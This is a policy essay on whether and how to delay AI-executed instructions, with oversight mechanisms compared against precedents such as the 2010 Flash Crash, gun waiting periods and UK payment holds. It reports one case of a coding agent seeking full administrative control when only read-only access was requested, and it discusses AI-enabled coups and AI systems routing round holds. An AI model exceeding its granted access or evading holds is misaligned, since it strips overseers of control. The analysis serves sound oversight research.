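The benefits of the two precautions also differ. A pause in development gives researchers time to make the next system safer, whereas a hold gives someone time to notice a mistaken or criminal order and cancel it, without changing the system itself. A hold would not protect anyone from an AI that had found a way round it.

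## What are the cases for and against slowing instructions that AI carries out?

The bank's hold on large payments guards against harmful orders from the principal, the person or body whose instructions the AI system carries out. Faithful execution means carrying out an order as the principal intended, whether or not the order was wise. The danger therefore remains even when the system works perfectly, because a system that understands orders more accurately also carries out the harmful ones more accurately.

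The person giving an instruction may be mistaken, angry, deceived or malicious. An administrator might order the deletion of the wrong archive, a firm's owner might dismiss her entire staff after an argument, a clerk might send money to a fraudster who has imitated his director's voice, and a police chief might order the arrest of everyone who signed a petition. In 2026, some agents failed in a different way by exceeding their authority. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked for read-only access to billing records and the coding agent sought full administrative control.

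A hold might also catch orders that an agent has misread. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* links the risk of misreading to agents working with less human oversight. Rascoff and Revesz want analysts to count side benefits like this one, but the argument for slowing orders doesn't depend on it.

### Orders that used to need many people

The case for delay starts from how organisations carried out large orders before AI. A police chief who wanted to find the people who had signed a petition needed officers to do it, and any of those officers could object, warn someone or work slowly. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, but it gave people time to block or escape a bad order.

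A simple model shows how much protection against illegal orders can come from needing more people to carry them out. Suppose an order fails if any one of ten officers refuses, and each officer would obey a plainly illegal order 80 percent of the time. If they decide independently, all ten will comply about 11 percent of the time (0.8^10). If one officer and an AI system can do the whole job, the order will be carried out 80 percent of the time, and if the chief needs no officers, it will be carried out every time. But needing more people also means that more proper orders are blocked. If each officer refuses a proper order 2 percent of the time, the ten will block it about 18 percent of the time.

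Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, think that a state's need for people's cooperation is much of what keeps it tied to its citizens' interests. A government can't antagonise its police and army too much, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Organisations and their members can also refuse particular orders, and officials use their judgement when they apply the law. AI weakens these checks by letting a state automate surveillance and force. Kulveit and colleagues add that this would appeal to rulers who want control, because AI systems that obey properly don't build up power of their own or defy a superior out of personal conviction.

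The most extreme bad order is an order to seize power. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how AI companies use systems they have not released, argues that a traditional coup needs many conspirators but a small group with highly advanced AI could stage one without them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the institute Forethought, made the fullest version of this argument with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and he discusses it in the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, and so no longer have to win anyone over. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a dictator with an army and police force of drones and robots "designed to follow orders with total loyalty". The people who seize power this way may already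 hold office, which would make it a "self-coup".

Nobody has staged a coup like this, so these works reason about what would happen if machines took over the jobs of soldiers and officials. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises several scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues', for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. The case for slowing orders does not depend on further progress, because an organisation loses friction as soon as one AI system does the work of a department whose members could have objected.

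A stronger objection is that human reluctance may never have been much of a safeguard. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that ideologies have driven people to commit genocide, and the perpetrators of such crimes recruited the thousands of participants they needed. Officers who fear punishment or copy one another do not decide independently, so the 11 percent in the example is too optimistic. Friction probably did more to slow bad orders and limit their scale than to prevent them. It is also unclear how much of that protection a deliberate delay can restore, because a delay adds time but not the judgement that human subordinates exercised.

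### Forms of execution friction

Execution friction is the time, cost and human consent required before an instruction takes effect. One form is a fixed waiting period during which someone can cancel the order. Another is a rule requiring a second person to approve the order before the system acts. The system might also ask the principal to confirm any irreversible step. A rate limit caps how much the system can do in a given time, such as the number of accounts it may close in an hour.

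How well the first three work depends on what is wrong with the principal.

| | Mistaken | Angry | Deceived | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Helps if the principal checks again | Helps if the anger fades in time | Helps if the truth comes out in time | Helps only if someone else can cancel the order |
| Second approver | Helps if the approver understands the order | Usually helps | Helps unless the fraud fools both people | Helps unless the approver is an accomplice or afraid |
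| Confirmation of irreversible steps | Helps if the principal reads the request | Helps little | Helps little | Doesn't help |

A rate limit reduces the damage done before anyone notices a problem, whatever the principal's state of mind. If a system is closing 2,000 accounts an hour by mistake and someone spots it after half an hour, 1,000 customers have lost their accounts. A limit of 20 an hour would reduce that number to ten. But a rate limit doesn't reduce the damage from a single enormous payment.

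The table's only measures against a malicious principal involve another person. A dictator who has to wait a day can still have his order carried out the next morning. The argument from coups therefore supports a second approver, or a waiting period during which someone independent learns of the order and has the authority to stop it. Advising the firm's owner to sleep on her decision is a much more modest proposal that requires only a delay.

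European law already requires a related kind of friction. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and policing, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers be able to disregard or reverse a system's output and safely halt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

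Under one provision, when a system identifies a person remotely from biometric data, such as an image of a face, the organisation using it may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the requirement disproportionate. In these uses, the state has great power over the person identified, so the argument about obedient police most strongly supports requiring a second person there.

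Article 14 is only a partial model for slowing orders. It covers foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, but most of its details concern a sensible person correcting a system's wrong or misleading output. If the overseer gives the harmful order, the person who controls the stop button is the one causing the harm. The article also sets no waiting period, and it does not yet bind most of the systems it covers. The National Law Review reported that an amendment in July 2026 had moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

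### Emergencies and fast attacks

Some instructions are useless if they are carried out late. An engineer who smells gas and tells an AI system to shut a valve needs it to act at once. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which classified nearly a million actions by AI agents, found a group of agents that respond to fire emergencies and provide fire-safety information. Anthropic can't rule out that some of these actions were simulations, but people are at least preparing to use agents for such work.

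A legislator could exempt urgent orders, and the safer way is to exempt in advance types of action that do little harm if the alarm is false, such as issuing a warning, closing a valve or calling an ambulance. An exemption for anything the principal calls an emergency would release many of the orders that the rule exists to hold, because angry principals feel that their orders are urgent and malicious ones will say that they are.

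That reply still leaves some losses. An official may need to release water from a dam, flooding farms, to stop it from collapsing on a town. The order is urgent, irreversible and harmful, so no list of harmless actions will include it. A second approver who is always on call would do better than a fixed timer, because a person can agree within a minute when the reasons are good. But some emergencies will leave less than a minute, and sometimes the approver won't answer. The European vaccine suspensions did harm mainly because they applied to everyone, which is a warning for whoever writes the rule.

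Attacks on computer networks are a harder case, because the attacker can use AI too. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of task AI systems can complete reliably doubles about every four months. Length here means the time a skilled person would need, so the estimate doesn't measure how fast an attack unfolds, but it does mean that defenders should expect attacks that need fewer pauses for human direction. If a defender has to wait an hour before cutting off an infected server, the attacker may have copied everything on it by then.

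Supporters of delay can answer that much defensive work is reversible. A rule could let an AI system cut off a server or suspend an account immediately, and delay only steps such as wiping machines or striking back at the attacker's computers. A company could also write standing orders telling the system to isolate any machine that shows certain signs of infection. People would then make the judgement earlier, when colleagues have time to question it.

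A reversible step can still do harm before someone reverses it, as when a hospital's doctors lose access to patient records for an afternoon. A standing order takes effect without anyone looking at the particular case. An attacker could fake the signs of infection to trigger such an order, or to deceive the person instructing the AI, and so get the hospital's network shut down. The need for speed is a decisive objection to a uniform delay on every order, but it counts against delaying irreversible steps only when those steps are themselves urgent.

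### Rivals who don't wait

A company or country that accepts delay may lose to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues' account of human refusal supports friction, but they also give a strong reason to doubt that anyone will keep it. They expect AI to make decisions about investment and supply better and faster than people. Companies that kept strict human oversight could then become uncompetitive, and countries that relied on people for defence or regulation could fall behind those that gave AI more power. In that case, the more careful companies and countries would lose influence, and most instructions would be carried out without friction anyway.

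Developers of AI agents report that checking every step slows work down. Until August 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, asked most users to approve actions one by one. After Anthropic replaced most of these requests with an automated check, the agent worked nine times longer between interruptions, according to the company's *Running auto mode in production*. Business customers who adopted the new setting also completed about 25 percent more code changes. Anthropic sells the product, and customers who chose the setting may already have been more productive, which could explain part of the 25 percent gain.

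These figures also measure the burden of approving nearly everything, and a narrower rule would interrupt much less. In Anthropic's sample of agents' actions, only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an agent takes 500 steps in a working day, a hold on irreversible steps would affect about four, too few to put many companies out of business.

The 0.8 percent figure needs some care, however, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and the company could not inspect the underlying data by hand. Nearly half the actions came from software engineering, where people can usually restore an earlier version. The study also assessed each action separately, so it would not count a series of small reversible steps that together ruin someone. Agents that trade shares or direct weapons routinely take irreversible steps, so the objection still largely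 applies to those uses.

A law that bound every company in a market would remove the disadvantage to careful companies within that market, as other safety rules do. Binding foreign companies and armies would require a verifiable international agreement. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the wider process they describe. The prediction that careful organisations will lose is also theoretical, and some customers may prefer a bank whose AI system can't empty their accounts in a second.

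### Users who move to unguarded tools

People can also avoid friction by changing their tools or settings. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with all approval requests switched off. About 62 percent of users had at some point switched them off or told the tool to stop asking about commands. Gusto, a payroll company and Anthropic customer, found that fatigue from the requests was pushing its engineers to skip the checks entirely.

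A user who leaves a tool because it makes him wait may also lose its other protections. This is a substitute risk, like the private wells that worried Whitman. People with the most to hide are the most likely to leave, so delays within a tool protect mainly against mistakes and bad temper.

One remedy is to impose the delay where the order takes effect. If a bank delays every large payment, the customer gains nothing by using a different AI system to request one. A land registry could do the same for house sales. This works well wherever an action has to pass through a regulated institution. It doesn't help when the principal owns everything needed to carry out the order, as when a company deletes its own records or a government directs its own drones.

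### Do people read what they approve?

Requiring consent before an AI acts fails as a safeguard if people consent without thinking. In its August 2026 article, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 97 percent of the permission requests they saw. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so the company ran an experiment. Through a research firm, it hired 1,053 paid testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. At some point in each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it.

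If two people of that kind reviewed the command independently, the chance that at least one refused it would be only about 25 percent. So a second approver who works through a queue of requests may add little protection.

Tiredness was only part of the problem. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fewer requests would help, but even fresh reviewers missed more than four in five dangerous commands. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to critical systems themselves.

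People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of its requests for single steps. A separate analysis by Anthropic found that people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions in coding sessions but only 20 percent of the execution decisions. This suggests asking users to approve a whole plan, described by what it will do, instead of each command. But a user may reject a plan because she dislikes the design, which doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous one.

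More experienced users also supervise differently. Users with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from about 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when something goes wrong. That is a sensible way to supervise work that people can undo, but an interruption can come too late for actions they can't undo, such as sending an email.

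Human involvement also appears to fall as tasks become more complex. In Anthropic's sample of agents outside Claude Code, 73 percent of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way, but the share was 87 percent for the simplest tasks and 67 percent for highly complex ones, where checking each step becomes impractical. A rule that only requires "a human in the loop" may therefore be easiest to satisfy on simple tasks, where it matters least.

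In the experiment, though, the user was judging a step that the agent had proposed, not one she had ordered, and could refuse it if she didn't want it. A principal who has given a harmful order wants the step to happen, so asking her to confirm it will probably stop even fewer bad orders than the experiment suggests. The owner dismissing her staff will click "yes" while she is still angry. A waiting period is less exposed to this problem because it depends on someone having second thoughts, or finding out, before the time runs out, rather than on anyone paying attention when the order is given.

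### Who holds the power to block?

Anybody who can stop an order has power over the person giving it. When people carried out orders, thousands of soldiers and clerks each had a little of this power. A rule that requires the consent of one named person concentrates it. An opponent could bribe or threaten that person, and an official could obstruct a newly elected government by never approving its lawful orders. If the AI company operates the hold, it gains a say over its customers' decisions, including those of governments.

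The company may be the wrong party to control holds on an AI's instructions. *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next system and starts using it for their own ends. A hold would not restrain the executive if they could lift it, but giving control of it to someone outside the company would make that person powerful in turn.

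Requiring several approvers reduces the problem. Suppose an organisation names five people, any two of whom can together approve an order. Each person has a 10 percent chance of refusing a good order and a 10 percent chance of approving a bad one.

| | Good order blocked | Bad order approved |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of five | 0.05% | 8% |

The larger group almost never blocks a good order and approves slightly fewer bad ones. Requiring three of the five to approve would bring both error rates to just under 1 percent, but finding a third person would take longer. These figures assume that the five decide independently. If the principal appoints them all, or they work in the same office and defer to the same chief, they may do little better than one person.

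A rule could also let the blocker delay an order instead of vetoing it. The order would go ahead after a few days unless a court or a board extended the hold. A hostile official could then delay a lawful order but couldn't stop it. But a bad order would also go ahead unless somebody persuaded the court or board in time, so the rule would have to ensure that people outside the organisation heard about it.

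Limiting the hold to irreversible steps also narrows the blocker's power. If it covers eight actions in every thousand, nobody can run an organisation by refusing consent. But those eight may include all the arrests or large payments, so the blocker would have more control than the percentage suggests.

A rule could also require anyone who blocks an order to record their reasons. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* cites a concern that it is harder to trace who is accountable for what autonomous systems do. A record of who gave, approved or refused each order would make this easier, and would let a court examine an official who blocked too much. It would help much less against a leader who already controlled the courts.

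## What do existing delays between order and execution show?

Exchanges, gun shops and banks already delay customers' orders, and researchers have studied some of the results. These delays resemble a hold on AI-executed instructions more than the vaccine suspensions or drug approval do, because in those cases governments withheld a product from everyone.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss within about fifteen minutes. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, by the staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares.

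According to the staff, the trouble began with an order from a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, that wanted to protect itself in case the shares it owned fell. At 2:32 p.m. it started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, "but without regard to price or time", according to the staff's description quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues.

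A program like this sells faster as a panic grows. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, it sells 900 in the next, and if frightened traders exchange 50,000, it sells 4,500. Heavy trading also doesn't mean many people want to keep the contracts, because intermediaries buy them only to resell. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the intermediaries' combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level.

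Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the share market. Falling share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share drops to a set price. There were almost no buyers for many of these orders. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for about $40 at 2:46, for one cent at 2:49, and for about $39.50 by 2:50. The previous section suggested standing orders so that AI systems could respond quickly to network attacks. The stop-loss orders show the danger of that approach, because brokers carried them out as written in conditions their owners had probably never imagined.

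At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard was set to trigger when the next trades would move the price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could submit, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none of them. Trading then reopened with an auction. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, said that the price rose by more than 40 points in the next three minutes.

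It is less certain that the pause caused the recovery. According to the staff report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased and buying interest increased during those five seconds. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets, but it had an interest in praising its own safeguard. In *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) found that trade reports for a large fund tracking the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the lag reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the late reports began to be labelled as delayed, and the recovery began immediately. Traders may have returned because they could finally tell which prices were out of date. Aldrich and colleagues add that the feed might not have been corrected without the pause, so both could have mattered.

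Researchers also disagree about the cause of the crash. Aldrich and colleagues think the staff's explanation fits the data. Menkveld (2017), in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash*, puts more weight on a breakdown in arbitrage. Arbitrageurs normally connect a large seller in one market to buyers in others, but if they withdraw, the seller can trade only with local buyers. In their published paper, *The Flash Crash*, Menkveld and Bart Yueshen call their evidence for this "suggestive". They also found that half of the fund's sell orders were limit orders, which set a worst acceptable price, so "without regard to price" is a little too strong.

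The US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of "spoofing", or placing large orders he didn't intend to fill. Aldrich and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that his orders caused the crash, because they were too far from the market price to have much effect. In a 2016 settlement, announced in the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders that day. His admission doesn't establish that the market would have avoided the crash without him.

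None of these accounts says that the fund's program misread its instructions. The TRADE's *Mutual fund algo was 'flash crash' smoking gun* reports that the same fund had sold a similar amount within the previous year, using a program that took account of price, time and volume. The company could therefore have given a safer order, so the crash is a good example of the danger of carrying out instructions faithfully.

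The five-second pause did not correct the order. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, when the market was already rising. If the pause helped, it did so by giving other traders time to respond. A pause could help AI trading systems in the same way, because they also trade with buyers who can respond. An order to delete an archive or arrest a crowd involves no buyers, so a five-second pause would achieve nothing unless somebody was watching.

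### Do traders rush to beat a halt?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move by a set amount. In the United States, a 7 or 13 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops the share market for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall closes it for the day. Critics worry about a "magnet effect", in which people who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it.

China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a breaker that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index fell by 5 percent and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On 4 January the index reached both limits, the second only seven minutes after trading resumed. It reached both again on 7 January, and the authorities withdrew the rule that week. An investor who saw the market reopen down 5 percent knew that a further fall of two points would keep her from selling until the next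 day, so it made sense to sell immediately.

The market was already falling, however, so these two days can't show how much the breaker contributed. Better evidence comes from *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, a study of Chinese index futures, which found that a price fall became more likely when a market-wide halt was imminent. Research described by MIT's Sloan School of Management similarly found that prices became more volatile and trading increased as the market approached the limit. Chen, one of the researchers, warned that a breaker "could backfire" if regulators set its limit too tightly. He also pointed out that a halt stops investors with legitimate reasons to trade as well as those who are panicking.

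Other studies contradict this. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, found that as prices approached the limit, trading slowed and falling prices began to reverse, whether or not the exchange had published the limit. If traders were racing towards a known limit, publishing it should have made a difference. A World Federation of Exchanges study, reported by Global Trading, also found that traders avoided aggressive trading just before market-wide halts and that returns stabilised afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run these systems, but Clapham's results support its conclusion.

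Design may explain part of the difference. China's two limits were only two percentage points apart, and the second stopped trading for the rest of the day. A short interruption gives investors much less reason to rush to sell before it begins. This explanation fits the studies, but none of them tested it directly.

A hold on AI instructions could create a similar incentive if it applied only above a certain size. Suppose a bank delays any payment over £10,000. An impatient owner who wants to send £50,000 could ask her AI system to make six smaller payments instead, with no extra effort. The bank could prevent this by adding up payments to the same recipient over several days. A hold on every order of a given kind avoids this problem because the wait is the same however the order is divided.

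### Waiting for a handgun

Many American states have required handgun buyers to wait, typically two to seven days, before receiving the gun. Anger and suicidal impulses often pass quickly, so the delay might prevent deaths even if nobody investigates the buyer. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017), in *Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths*, tested this with data on every change in these laws from 1970 to 2014. They compared changes in deaths in states that adopted a waiting period with changes in other states over the same years. For example, if gun homicides fell by 20 percent in the adopting states and 5 percent in the others, they would attribute roughly the difference to the law.

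"Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths" (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) estimated that waiting periods cut gun homicides by about 17 percent, or about 36 a year in a state with an average number of gun deaths. Homicides by other means did not rise significantly, so people who had to wait apparently didn't turn to other weapons.

States choose their own gun laws, and a state that adopts a waiting period may be changing in other ways too. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a five-day wait on 19 states from February 1994 to November 1998. They again found a 17 percent reduction. The law also required background checks, but some states ran instant checks with no wait, which helped separate the two effects. The estimated effect of the checks varied across statistical models, while the effect of the wait on homicide persisted in all of them.

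The result still calls for some caution. Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for everything that changed differently across states, such as policing and drug use. The finding also depends partly on which states count as having had a waiting period. Luca and colleagues classified 16 states differently from Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook, who studied the same law in 2000, though the later classification seems more careful.

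The evidence on suicide is weaker. Over the full period, waiting periods reduced gun suicides by an estimated 7 to 11 percent, but this result did not hold when the researchers allowed each state its own long-term trend. In some models, suicides by other methods offset part of the fall, so delaying access to one means of suicide may save fewer lives than the fall in gun suicides suggests.

The wait can also harm people who need protection. A woman whose former husband has threatened to kill her may want a gun that night. MSN quotes Malhotra's remark that the law "doesn't take guns away from anybody", but she may need one before the wait ends. The homicide figures partly answer this objection, because they include anyone murdered while waiting and the total still fell. They do not include beatings that a gun might have prevented, and the wait can still harm a particular woman despite the lower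 total. The Brady Act dealt with such cases by letting the local police chief certify that a buyer needed a handgun at once because of a threat to life.

When instant background checks on gun buyers became available nationally in 1998, the federal waiting period ended and many states dropped theirs. Lawmakers had treated the wait as time for the police to check the buyer, and apparently overlooked the benefit of the delay itself.

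Of the existing delays, the waiting period for gun purchases is the most similar to a hold on an angry principal's order. A business owner who dismisses her staff after an argument may also feel differently in two days. In one respect, delay is more valuable for AI, because a gun buyer still has to decide to shoot, while an AI system ordered to dismiss the staff can do so without a further decision from the owner. But the evidence concerns temporary motives, and someone who has planned a murder for weeks can wait another five days.

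### Holding a suspicious payment

British banks used to be in much the same position as an obedient AI system. Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, explain that a bank could warn a customer that someone might be defrauding him but ultimately had to carry out any valid instruction. In authorised push payment fraud, criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, so the instruction is genuine even though the reason for it is false.

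According to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), since 30 October 2024 a bank has been allowed to delay a payment if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, and it may hold the payment only for as long as it needs to make further enquiries. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* gives the limit as a further 72 hours. If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to find grounds for suspicion and can then hold the money until the end of Friday.

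According to the government's policy note on *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, the extra time is for contacting the customer or other relevant people. Financial Institutions News' *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (2024) reports that the regulations also set out how the bank should tell the payer about the delay and make the bank bear some liability. This liability gives banks a reason not to hold payments carelessly.

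These documents explain how the holds should work but don't report how much fraud they have stopped. Judging the results would require that figure and the number of genuine payments delayed. Suppose a bank holds 1,000 payments of £5,000 each, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its calls persuade 60 of the victims to cancel. The holds save £300,000 and delay 900 honest customers' payments, so they are worthwhile if the average delay costs an honest customer less than about £333. Most delays probably cost far less, but a late payment for a house could cost much more.

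The call may also fail. A fraudster can tell the victim to expect it and what to say, and a rushed bank employee may treat it as a formality, much as users of AI agents approve nearly every request. A hold gives the bank time to reach a relative or the police, but it helps only if the bank uses that time.

The British rule is the best existing model for protecting someone who has been deceived into giving an order. It affects few orders because it requires a specific suspicion, and the delay ends as soon as the bank has made its decision. A company could copy the rule for its AI system, for example by holding a transfer to a new supplier until someone has phoned the supplier on a known number. But the rule does not let a bank hold a payment because the customer himself is dishonest, or because it thinks he is making a foolish investment, so it offers no precedent for delaying malicious orders.

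### What makes a delay work?

The four delays differ in ways that help to explain their results.

| | Length | What can happen during it | Urgent cases | Can the order go elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-mini pause | 5 seconds | Traders change their orders and an auction sets a new price | No exception | Yes, share trading continued |
| China's circuit breaker | 15 minutes, then the rest of the day | Investors reconsider | No exception | Hardly, since it covered the whole market |
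| Handgun wait | Typically 2 to 7 days | Anger fades, and police may check the buyer | The Brady Act allowed an exception for threats to life | Yes, where the law covered only licensed dealers |
| UK payment hold | Up to 72 hours beyond the next business day | The bank makes enquiries | The bank must release the payment once it has decided | Possibly, through another bank or type of payment |

The right length for a delay depends on what has to happen before the order goes ahead. Trading programs can respond in five seconds, but an angry person may need days to calm down, and a bank needs only as long as it takes to reach its customer. A one-hour hold on all AI instructions would be too long for a trade and probably too short for someone acting in anger.

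The handgun evidence suggests that anger can pass without anyone intervening, but a deceived customer will still believe the lie after the delay unless somebody gives him new information. If an AI system holds an order because it suspects deception, it should also notify a person who can investigate.

The handgun and payment rules handle urgent cases differently. Under the Brady Act, a buyer had to persuade an official that she was in danger to avoid the wait, which guards against false claims but takes time she may not have. The British rule delays only payments the bank suspects are fraudulent, so most urgent payments go through without a request for an exception, but the bank will miss some fraud. For AI instructions, a hold based on suspicion would burden honest users less, while a fixed hold would be more reliable where nobody can tell bad orders from good ones in advance.

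In every case, it matters whether the order can be carried out elsewhere. The E-mini pause did not stop Accenture's shares from falling to one cent several minutes later on other exchanges, which is why CME Group wanted the same procedures everywhere. The Brady Act's wait applied to licensed dealers, so a buyer could avoid it by finding a private seller. The Payments Association notes that the draft British rules covered only sterling payments within the UK, so a fraudster may ask his victim to send euros abroad instead. An AI system could look for a route with no hold even if its principal had never thought of avoiding one. An instruction to complete a payment "by any available method" could be enough to prompt this, which is another reason to impose the hold where the order takes effect.

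## Which AI-executed instructions does the precautionary argument cover?

Even a hold that nobody can get around will do more harm than good if it stops the wrong instructions. Critics and defenders of precaution both have tests for which instructions to stop. Critics such as Sunstein compare the harm a precaution prevents with its downsides. Defenders such as Gardiner ask whether the worst case is so bad that those downsides hardly matter.

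Nobody seems to have published a study that applies both tests to orders that AI carries out. The closest work is Kaivanto's comparison of the costs of wrongly blocking and wrongly allowing an innovation. Kaivanto points out that the cost of a mistaken intervention depends on the intervention's details, so a regulator has to compare specific measures, not "precaution" in general. The rule and policy comparison that follow extend this approach to single orders. Their dollar figures are invented, so they show how the tests work, not how large the risks are.

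### A break-even rule

Suppose a company's AI system waits two hours before carrying out an order, so that someone has time to notice a problem. Let *m* be the chance that the order is bad and *H* the harm it would do. If the hold catches a share *r* of bad orders, it saves *m* × *r* × *H* on average. Against that, the company pays a routine cost *c* for waiting. There is also a chance *e* that the order was a good one that couldn't wait, in which case the delay costs a further *D*. The hold is worth having when

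*m* × *r* × *H* > *c* + *e* × *D*

The answer can vary widely between instructions. A user might tell the system to sort a team's files into new folders, which someone can undo, or to send $5 million to a new supplier abroad. An engineer who thinks attackers have entered the company's network might tell it to cut off several servers.

| | Sort files | Send $5 million | Cut off servers |
|---|---|---|---|
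| Chance the order is bad (*m*) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of bad orders the hold catches (*r*) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Harm from a bad order (*H*) | $500 | $5 million | $100,000 |
| Expected saving | $2.50 | $25,000 | $500 |
| Routine cost (*c*) | $5 | $200 | about $0 |
| Chance of an emergency (*e*) | 0% | 1% | 50% |
| Cost of delay in an emergency (*D*) | – | $500,000 | $1 million |
| Expected cost | $5 | $5,200 | $500,000 |
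| Worth delaying? | No | Yes | No |

The hold on the files would be worth its cost only if a bad order did more than $1,000 of damage. The hold on the transfer is worth its cost unless fewer than about one in 480 such orders are bad. The hold on the servers would cost $500,000 and save only $100,000 even if every order were bad and the hold caught them all, so no value of *m* would justify it. It would be worth its cost only if the chance of a real attack fell below one in 2,000.

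A long series of small tasks can justify some checking even when a single one doesn't, because an agent may build the rest of its work on an early mistake. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) calculated when an agent should stop for a check to finish correctly in the least time. They tested the resulting schedule on 48 people, who finished about 13.5 percent faster than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of them preferred it. Because these checks save time in ordinary work, they don't need a precautionary principle to justify them. Checking every step can be too much work, and one participant in an earlier round of interviews would rather have done the task themselves.

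*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to have an agent refer a decision to a person if its chance of success is too low, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. This rule gives the same answers as the break-even rule for the files and the transfer, but it leaves out the harm that waiting can cause. An agent following it would stop to ask before wiping an infected server, even while an attacker was copying the data.

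### How many bad orders would a delay catch?

The 50 percent for *r* is the least certain figure in the table. The hold on the transfer needs to catch only about 10 percent of bad orders to pay for itself. In Anthropic's experiment, 13.6 percent of paid testers refused a dangerous command. At that rate the hold would save $6,800 and cost $5,200, so it would still narrowly pay for itself.

Asking the AI system to think again catches few bad actions. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks, such as bookings, in which the agent's own pages contained a fact about a person that should have stopped it. Researchers copied runs just before the final click, then let one copy carry on and asked the other whether the action should go ahead. The question reduced harmful confirmations by only 5.3 percentage points, or 11.5 points if the agent reasoned in writing. It takes seconds and reduced harmless completions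 by less than 3 points, so it is probably worth asking before serious actions. But it can't replace a phone call to the supplier, which brings in information the system doesn't have.

A hold prevents harm only if someone can use it to stop the instruction. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, analysed 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. The missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for economic and informational harms, and technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

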